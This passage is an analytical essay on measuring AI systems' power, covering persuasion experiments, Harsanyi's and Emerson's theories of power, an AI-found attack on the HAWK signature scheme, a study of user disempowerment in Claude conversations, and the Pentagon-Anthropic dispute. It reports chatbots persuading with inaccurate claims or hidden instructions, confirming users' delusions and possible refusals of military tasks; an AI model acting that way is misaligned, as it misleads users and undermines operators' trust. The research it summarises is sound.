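The two versions of GPT-4o had the same name and probably about the same size, but differed in the training that followed the initial, most expensive stage. An entry that names its holder only as "GPT-4o" is therefore too vague to use. An assessor also can't assume that a small model is harmless. The researchers took one small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model, which picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching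 the older GPT-4o.

These gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, about 30% of the claims that the researchers checked were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. An assessor who recorded only the persuasive effect would miss this difference in accuracy.

Later work found that persuasive effects also differ by model, audience and country. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Smithsonian Magazine reported on an experiment in which Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot, while Harris supporters moved a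 little over two points toward Trump after talking to a pro-Trump bot. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The effects differed by topic and country, so an entry measured on British voters may be a poor guide to the effect on Indian investors. The comparison group read information cards that favored the same side as the chatbot, so the results measure how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading. The effect would probably look larger if the comparison group had received no information.

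They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, but the count did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or behavior. An assessor therefore can't fill in the effect on the odds by judging how manipulative the transcripts look.

### Does the effect repeat, and does it last?

An average effect can be large and still be unreliable. The gap between the two petition studies is a small example. When Hackenburg and colleagues changed the persuasion strategies, some of the models and two of the petitions for the second study, M rose by about 7 points. A charity that repeated the study with its own petition would probably get a different figure again. But every strategy in the second study raised signing, so the basic result does not depend on one particular choice of words.

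The AI models' lead over human persuaders was fairly consistent as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a lead of 3.0 to 9.6 points on all ten policy issues they tested. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups defined by traits such as age and politics. None of the 275 human persuaders in their first two studies reliably outdid the AI.

These effects fade over time. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 answered. Among those people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered the donation group another chance to give about four and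 a half months later, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

How much this fading matters depends on the issue. A signature stays on a petition after the signer has forgotten the cause, and a charity can spend a donation the same week. But an opinion that someone forms in January is much less useful to a candidate in a November election. An entry about opinions should include when the researchers measured them, and an entry about votes should count only effects that last until polling day.

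A campaign could try to offset fading by repeating its message, but little is known about how persuasion builds over many conversations. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, but their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly. The experiment concerned personal advice, and the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so the results are weak evidence about a political campaign with good records.

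### From paid surveys to ordinary use

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to pay attention. The best test of what happens without such payment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Another had an unmodified chatbot. A third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

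Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely their answers vary, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

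Lack of opportunity is probably a large part of the explanation. People who use a chatbot to plan meals and write emails may seldom mention economic policy. An open argument may also work better than a sly remark of the same length, and the comparison among the three groups does not separate these explanations. Either way, an estimate for ordinary life has to include the chance that the conversation happens at all. As a rough guide,

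average effect on everyone = share who have the conversation × effect on those who do

If one person in twenty were willing to have the open conversation, and those people responded like Kalla's participants, the 21-point effect would shrink to about 1 point across the population. The number of people reached can matter more than skill at persuasion. A chatbot that persuades 200 of the 1,000 people who stop to talk to it gains fewer supporters than an advertisement that persuades 2,000 of its million viewers.

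Evidence from campaigns is thin. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages before the November midterms, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A campaign can't know how many votes the messages changed unless it withheld them from a random group of voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests only that turning the ability to persuade into real-world influence may be harder than it looks.

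Kalla's result fits both arguments, but it is one experiment on one economic policy. Small effects are also hard for outsiders to detect, because an election has no control group to separate them from the other causes of the result. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close race if the chatbot had enough users. The main concern would then be the company that sets a popular chatbot's default behavior, because a campaign has to find its own listeners and starts with far fewer.

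### Targets that learn to resist

An entry can also become outdated because its targets grow wary. Orchinik and Rand gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. In one of their two experiments, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference.

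A chatbot can persuade people even when they know it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot under three conditions. With no label, support for the policy it argued for rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, support rose by 13.1 points. When the label also showed the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points. The plain label probably failed to reduce the effect because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

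These are before-and-after figures, so the 12.6 points may include drift that the chatbot did not cause. The difference between the groups does not have this problem, because the labels were randomly assigned. The estimated effect of revealing the instructions was protective for all 60 policies in the experiment.

People in both experiments saw the warning just before they talked. Whether they would still be on guard a month later is unknown, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that users may get so used to such notices that the notices stop working. Even with the warning, about half of the effect remained.

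The petition chatbots were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so the 19.7-point figure comes from people who had not been warned. The circumstances field should include this. A warning might halve that figure too, but this is a guess, because effects on opinions have been poor predictors of effects on signing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's instructions also led people to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to favor stronger penalties against it. A campaign caught using such a chatbot could therefore lose goodwill as well as persuasive power.

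## What influence costs and what refusal costs

Dahl's measure gives how much A changes the probability that B will do something, but leaves out what A gives up to exert that influence and what B would lose by refusing. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a measure of power is inadequate without both. He expressed them as opportunity costs, meaning the value of what someone gives up by choosing one course over another. The *costs* of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its *strength* is what B would lose by refusing.

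A's costs matter because a method that works may be too expensive to use. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin imagines a customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell him a loaf of bread. The customer could pull out a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars, or pay the price on the tag. Offering a million dollars would almost certainly work, so by Dahl's measure alone, a customer with no cheaper method would have nearly complete power over the shopkeeper. In practice, he would go without bread rather than pay that much.

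The strength of A's power over B helps explain why B complies, but it doesn't show whether A is helping or coercing B. Baldwin compares a robber's "your money or your life" with a doctor who tells a patient that he will die within a year unless he can afford an expensive operation. Either man could die if he refuses, so the two demands would be about equally strong by Harsanyi's measure. They differ in the baseline, which is what would have happened without the robber or the doctor. The victim would have kept both his money and his life, but the patient would have died. An entry should therefore say whether refusing leaves the target worse off than the baseline or only means missing a gain.

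### Power as a schedule

Harsanyi treated power as a schedule that lists the effects an actor can get at each level of cost, much as a supply schedule lists what sellers will offer at each price. In Baldwin's example, few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but most would accept a million dollars an hour, so whether they are "willing" to do the job depends on the wage.

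Suppose an energy company can use either of two AI systems to get households to switch supplier. One sends text messages. The other makes phone calls, which a trained employee has to supervise. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Cost per household | Effect of texting (percentage points) | Effect of phoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| £0.10 | 15 | 0 |
| £1 | 25 | 0 |
| £10 | 29 | 2 |
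| £100 | 30 | 30 |

Both systems have the same maximum effect, 30 points. But with £10,000 to spend in a city of 100,000 households, the company could text everyone at 10p each and gain about 15,000 customers. With the phone system, it would do best to call 100 households at £100 each and gain about 30. The difference in cost would hardly matter if the company wanted only one very large customer, because £100 would then be trivial.

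A schedule also shows what a fall in prices would do. If one employee could supervise a hundred calls at once, the phone system's 30-point effect might cost £1 per household, and the same budget would win about 3,000 customers. The greatest effect would still be 30 points, so an entry that recorded only that figure would not show the change.

A promise costs the holder most when it works, because the holder then has to pay, while a threat costs the holder most when it fails, because the holder then has to carry it out or back down. If each has a 95% chance of working and would cost £10,000 to honor, the promise has an expected cost of £9,500 and the threat £500. A low expected cost to the holder can therefore be a warning sign if the means is a threat.

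### What operators and models pay

Computation is the easiest cost to record. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found, each for about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. One attack was on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model produced about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the AES work, so the price was roughly $100 per million tokens of output, including the cost of what the model read.

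Human supervision can add a lot to that cost. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but Anthropic's researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and write it up. At an assumed $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000. Failed attempts also cost money, and Anthropic's two figures are for attempts that worked. If, hypothetically, only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost $1 million.

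Using a method can take far fewer resources than discovering it. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Anthropic's technical paper on the HAWK attack, Straznickas and Weis report recovering keys for a small practice version of HAWK within a few hours on one server. They released their code, so the next person to use it needs server time but doesn't have to repeat the discovery. Through experiments with AI, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen discovered a method for solving old code-breaking challenges. The method, which he describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), solved three of them on a laptop in under seven minutes each.

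The main expense of persuasion may be getting people's attention. The petition researchers paid people to listen, but a campaign that can't do that would have to buy advertising.

Detection, shutdown and legal liability may never happen, so an entry should give the probability of each and the size of the loss it would cause. A 1% chance of a £1 million fine has an expected cost of £10,000. Adding that would double the energy company's cost of texting the whole city.

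Each entry should list who bears each cost, because it may not be the party that acts. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, most of the costs fell on OpenAI. A fine gives the operator a reason to be careful, but it affects what the agents do only if the operator can restrain them. The threat of shutdown might influence a model directly. An assessor can test this by checking whether the model behaves differently when shutdown is at stake, without having to decide whether the model minds being shut down.

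### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* that HAWK was still in its competition for new signature methods. HAWK's attractions included speed and short signatures.

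HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a simple grid disguised by a secret transformation, and anyone who works out an equivalent transformation can forge signatures. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the grid could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. It remained unclear whether an attacker could find one.

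Mythos Preview found an attack that uses only the public key to build a smaller lattice in which the symmetry appears as one of the shortest vectors, meaning the shortest steps from one grid point to another. The time needed to find such vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a smaller lattice greatly reduces the work. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, Straznickas and Weis calculate that the work needed to recover a key falls from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far too much to carry out. Anthropic says the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The fall from 150 bits to 108 is smaller than that, although the paper also gives a less cautious estimate of about 81 bits.

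Anthropic announced the attack on July 28, 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day. They had not decided overnight, since Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. The entry would look roughly like this:

| Field | HAWK attack |
|---|---|
| Holder | Mythos Preview agents and one Anthropic researcher |
| Target | HAWK's designers |
| Issue | Whether to keep HAWK in the competition |
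| Means | A mathematical proof and working code |
| Circumstances | A public review that invites attacks, on a method not yet in use |
| Baseline | Attacks by other researchers |
| Effect on the odds | Probably large for July 2026, unknown over several years |
| Reliability | Unknown, from a single case |
| Cost to the holder | About 60 hours and $100,000 of computation, plus staff time, all paid by Anthropic |
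| Cost of refusal | Defending a weakened method, or doubling its keys |
| Quality of evidence | Strong that the attack works, weaker on what the designers would otherwise have done |

The holder field should list the agents and the researcher together. Straznickas and Weis write that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted, and that the human authors mainly directed, organized and verified the work. The researcher running the agents knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic needs a separate entry, with the timing of the withdrawal as the issue, because it decided when the designers would see the attack and coordinated the public release with them.

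The $100,000 doesn't include the cost of the earlier research that the model built on. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. Daniël van Gent, whose work with Ludo Pulles supplied one of them, thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The same amount would not necessarily be enough to eliminate another candidate. Anthropic spent about as much on the AES attack, which works on only 7 of the method's 10 rounds and remains completely impractical, so no software needs to change.

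The target was the design team, since NIST never had to rule on the attack. But NIST probably influenced the team without doing anything. Third-round candidates could submit updated specifications, so the designers could have proposed larger keys. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that a secure HAWK would not be efficient enough to compete. The designers presumably expected NIST to choose something better. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, argued that Dahl's definition wrongly excludes this kind of influence, in which people act on how they expect someone else to react.

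The baseline is hard to fill in because other people were close to similar results. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), posted two days after Anthropic's announcement, describes a different attack. For HAWK-512, it requires searches in at most 385 dimensions, exactly halfway between the earlier proven figure of 513 and Anthropic's 257. Mureau and Pellet-Mary had probably started well before the announcement, given how technical the work is. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reported that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a weaker attack, in a draft dated July 17.

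The effect on the odds therefore depends on the deadline in the issue field. Without Mythos Preview, HAWK would very probably still have been in the competition at the end of July. It might well have dropped out within a year or two anyway, since Ducas said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. M could be near 1 for a withdrawal in July 2026 and much smaller for a withdrawal at any time before NIST chose a winner.

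### Is a sound argument a form of power?

Anthropic gave HAWK's designers a proof and a program that they could check, and did not bribe or threaten them. The sociologist Peter Blau, whom Baldwin criticizes, restricted power to punishments and threats, so he would not have called this power. Baldwin's broader definition includes changes in beliefs. The economist Dennis Mueller goes further and argues that, apart from the power that procedures give, political power belongs to people who have information.

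There is good reason to hesitate before counting a sound argument as power. If HAWK had been as secure as its designers believed, no amount of computation would have produced a correct proof that it wasn't. Anthropic could not choose whether HAWK had a weakness to reveal, whereas a charity running a petition chatbot can choose which petition it argues for.

A false alarm shortly before the announcement provides a partial comparison. On June 25, four researchers proposed a much faster attack on HAWK, but the attack relied on several untested assumptions. Saarinen tested it with help from AI models and found that one assumption failed. When he doubled the size of a toy version, a number that affects how often the attack has to repeat its search rose from 242 to 87,330. HAWK stayed in the competition. This is weak evidence that the designers would have resisted a bad argument, because the four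 researchers had said they were not claiming HAWK was broken.

A power profile should include rational persuasion, but it should report separately how the target responds to sound and unsound arguments. If only sound arguments work, the facts limit the AI system's power, but if unsound ones work just as well, the system can choose the outcome. In the large UK study, the most persuasive chatbots changed minds even while making inaccurate claims.

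A holder who makes only true claims can still influence events by choosing what to investigate. For example, a company that looked for flaws in only eight of NIST's nine candidates could affect the competition's outcome. Anthropic says it has begun auditing other cryptographic schemes, and its choice of schemes could matter even if it has no favorite.

Truth also protects a target less when claims are hard to check. The HAWK attack is fairly easy to test, because anyone with a suitable server can see whether the code recovers a key, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack. A hospital manager who receives a long technical argument from an AI system may lack the time or skill to check it, and may have to accept or reject it unchecked. The cost-of-refusal field should include the difficulty of checking, since a manager who refuses without checking may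 be ignoring a correct warning.

### Costs that have no common unit

One holder's costs are hard to compare with another's. Spending $100,000 is easy for a large AI company and impossible for most graduate students, and there is no agreed rate for converting a month of a researcher's time into a risk of prosecution. Comparing costs between opponents raises similar doubts. Schelling (1967) says in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* that Frederic Scherer prompted the paper by remarking that he could not see the logic of telling a nation to weigh its own costs against its enemy's.

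The lack of a common measure of value is a serious objection to any formula that subtracts A's costs from B's, but not to an entry that lists each cost in its own units. Baldwin points out that people can barter one cow for two pigs, or two sacks of wheat for five days of work, without such a measure.

A list still allows some comparisons. If two systems have the same effect, and one uses less money and staff time with no greater legal risk, that one is more efficient however the three are weighted. If it saves money but carries a greater legal risk, the person using the profile has to decide how much the risk matters. Comparing the same holder at two dates is easier. If Anthropic could repeat work like the HAWK attack for $10,000 with the same amount of staff time, standards agencies should expect more such attacks, even though nobody can say how that $10,000 compares with what the designers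 lost.

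## Dependence of users, institutions and states

A supplier can have power over a customer without threatening or promising anything, simply because the customer can't easily manage without it. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls as B can get it elsewhere more easily. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without ever using it.

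Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to draft discharge letters, but only one has kept its secretaries. If the supplier doubles its price, that hospital can cancel the contract, while the other will probably pay. The supplier might also ask the dependent hospital for access to patient records, which the letters don't require. An entry based on dependence should therefore name two issues: what the target needs (letters) and what the holder could get in return (a higher price, or the records).

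Dependence can run both ways. A supplier that earns half its income from one hospital depends on that hospital too. The two dependences don't cancel out, because each side can still extract concessions from the other. Emerson listed four ways to balance a relationship in which B depends more on A than A does on B. B can learn to want less of what A supplies, find another source, or join with others so that A has nobody else to deal with, as hospitals do when they negotiate jointly with a software company. B can also offer A something it values, such as status, so that A comes to need B more.

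Emerson gave no units for dependence and no rule for weighing B's wants against B's alternatives. His equation also assumes that A can withhold what B needs. A company that has downloaded an AI model and runs it on its own computers may be unable to work without it, but the developer can't take that copy away. Dependence on a system therefore doesn't by itself show that its developer has power over the user.

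### Taking the system away

The most direct way to measure dependence on an issue is to withdraw the system and see how well the target copes. Let N be how well a group performs if it has never had the system, S how well it performs with the system, and W how well it performs after losing the system and turning to the best substitute available. Then

benefit = S − N

loss on withdrawal = S − W

If the group has kept its old skills and staff and has no better substitute, W equals N, and the loss equals the benefit. If people are out of practice or their colleagues have left, W falls below N, and the loss is larger than the benefit. If a rival system is ready to take over, W is close to S, and the loss is small even when the benefit is large.

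The result depends on timing. A hospital that suddenly loses its letter-writing system may be badly disrupted that day, but with six months' notice it could hire secretaries. A sudden outage shows how bad the effects could be, while a withdrawal with notice better resembles a contract dispute. An assessor should measure W at several dates and state how much warning the target had.

Running the test on a few randomly chosen wards would probably understate a hospital's dependence, because staff on those wards could ask colleagues elsewhere for help. They couldn't do this if the supplier cut off the whole hospital. If the supplier cut off every hospital in the country, the hospitals would also have to compete with each other for secretaries.

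To tell whether a large loss gives anyone power, the assessor also has to ask whether some party could withhold the system and what the target would concede to keep it. The cost of refusal helps answer the second question because it includes the loss on withdrawal and the effects of anything else the holder might do.

### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Much of the evidence about individual users comes from reading their conversations with chatbots rather than from taking the chatbots away. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

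A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who could disempower a patient because he controls the patient's access to medicine and shapes the patient's beliefs about his own health. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers his own best interests.

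One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the remaining conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily at that rate. The share with moderate or severe potential of any kind varied a good deal by subject:

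| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Software made up about 40% of all Claude use. An average across subjects would therefore reflect the number of programmers using Claude more than the risk to someone asking whether to leave her husband.

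The researchers also found signs that the potential had become actual. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have acted on false beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had done something on the chatbot's advice that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a message that the chatbot had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

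Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. But the figures also have no baseline. Someone who sent an angry message that Claude drafted might have sent an equally angry one of her own. The study can't show how much Claude changed the odds of these outcomes, and it can't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

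In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher approval rate than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A developer therefore can't use satisfaction as evidence that its chatbot has no undue power over people. The ratings also don't show that users prefer such answers, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same question.

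In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, whether people had grown more willing to confide in them, or whether different people were leaving ratings.

The study's reliance scale, the part closest to Emerson's theory, runs from people who treat the AI as one tool among many to people who can't function without it. The researchers analyzed 3,850 conversations at the moderate and severe levels. In about a quarter of them, the user's other support had collapsed because friends, family or professionals were absent, estranged or unwelcome. These users had the fewest alternatives, so by Emerson's reasoning the chatbot, or the company that runs it, had the most power over them.

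A user who tells Anthropic's chatbot that she can't get through the day without it is making a prediction. She might cope well without it, or she might open a rival chatbot within the hour. If she switched, she would depend on chatbots in general but hardly at all on Anthropic.

An experiment could distinguish dependence on one company's chatbot from dependence on chatbots in general. Researchers could pay regular users to take part and randomly assign them to one of three groups for two weeks. One group would keep its usual chatbot. A second would give it up but could use a rival, which would show how much people depend on one company. A third would give up chatbots altogether, which would show how much people depend on the technology. Everyone would record whom they turned to about health, work and relationships, and how it went. The results would probably understate dependence, because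 the most dependent users would be the least likely to volunteer and it would be wrong to include people in crisis.

Dependence also differs from disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it. They don't count a sailor as disempowered if she uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars, because she still knows where she is and goes where she wants. But she depends on GPS, so whoever can switch it off has power over her.

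### Mammograms, colonoscopies and code

Benefit, reliance and power are different things, though people often treat them as the same when discussing institutions. Three well-known cases each provide good evidence of at most one of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

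In Dahl's sense, the AI also had some power over the radiologists. For women with cancer, using the AI raised the probability that screening would find it by 6.7 percentage points. Hardly anyone would object to this power. It belongs in a separate entry from the supplier's power over the hospital, which the trial did not examine.

The trial also did not measure reliance, because nobody took the AI away from radiologists who had become used to it. Its interim results do suggest how reliance could develop, since AI cut the number of readings by 44%. A clinic that screens 50,000 women a year and has every mammogram read twice would need 100,000 readings without AI and about 56,000 with it, and it might shrink its staff to match. If it then lost the AI, it could give only 28,000 women the old double reading. The other 22,000 would have to wait or accept a lower standard, even though every radiologist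 was as skilled as before.

Skills can decline too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, the share was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without the tool, a drop of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

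In the terms above, N is 28.4%, S (the rate with the tool) is 25.3% and W is 22.4%, so the benefit is −3.1 points and the loss on withdrawal is 2.9 points. Only the 6-point drop from N to W is statistically clear, and the two smaller differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the centers had come to rely on a tool that had never helped them.

The drop may not be due to lost skill. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to them, and it covered 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier and more rushed in the second period. A randomized trial could settle the question by giving the tool to half the doctors for several months and then testing everyone without it.

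The third case is Anthropic's own programming. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported that share in a securities filing and said that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Anthropic lost Claude and its engineers went back to their 2024 pace, its daily output of code would fall by about 98%.

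That doesn't mean the company would lose 98% of anything it values. The amount of code is a poor measure of the code's value, and the engineers could switch to another company's model. An AI system can therefore do a large share of a company's work without the company depending on it much.

It is also unclear who holds the power in this case, since Anthropic can't pressure itself by raising Claude's price. A software firm that bought Claude and used it just as heavily would have to worry about Anthropic's prices and terms. Within Anthropic, the more useful entry would describe Claude's power over what the company's software does, which depends on how carefully engineers review the code.

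### The Pentagon gives up Claude

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, was close to a withdrawal test for a state. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized in classified settings. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

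In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court noted that the two threats contradict each other, because using the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

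Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude varied by issue. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. Both could be right, since the military was already using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for unclassified work but not for classified work.

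How quickly each agency stopped using Claude is a crude measure of its dependence, because some agencies may have hurried to please the president. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself about six months, and Fortune reported that it kept using Claude during the war with Iran. The health department announced that it would disable Claude before telling its staff to find out what depended on it.

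Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military users were delaying the switch, and quoted a contractor who found that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The news site Parameter reported that some staff had gone back to querying datasets by hand in Excel. It also quoted the head of a security contractor, who said that certifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months.

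That estimate now looks too long. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that six months after the designation, officials described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. No public figures compare how well analysts worked before and after the change, so the size of the loss is unknown. The reports of frustration come mostly from contractors and users, who had their own reasons to complain.

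The dispute exposes a weakness in Emerson's equation as a prediction. In February, the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work more than on any other model, but it would not accept Anthropic's two limits. It expected the dependence to be temporary, and it objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. It could also find another source, one of Emerson's remedies, and was willing to accept the drawbacks of doing so.

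The Pentagon's power over Anthropic fell short in the same way. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still kept both limits, although it had agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its other restrictions.

### Who could have stopped Claude?

The government's case rested on a fear that Claude might fail the military when it mattered. At least four parties had some power in the dispute, and a profile would separate them like this:

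| Holder | Target | Issue | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Military staff | Whether a task gets done | Unknown, but refusals are possible |
| Anthropic | The Pentagon | How a Claude already in use behaves | About zero |
| Anthropic | The Pentagon | How the next Claude behaves | Large, if the Pentagon keeps buying |
| The Pentagon | Defense contractors | Whether to use Claude in military systems | Large |
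| Federal courts | The Pentagon | Whether the designation stands | Large |

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to support this. Once the military has a copy of Claude, that copy doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

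In August, the court struck down the designation under one law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

In September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under another law, upholding a parallel designation by a vote of 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion. Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In their reading, the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive.

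The two courts' factual points are consistent if the entries specify a time. Anthropic has almost no power over the Claude that the military is running during an operation, but over a year or two it has a lot of power over what the next Claude will refuse to do, since an old model soon falls behind. The Pentagon can limit that power by testing each version before approving it, as it already did, or by buying from someone else. Testing may miss a rare refusal, but that is true of any company's model.

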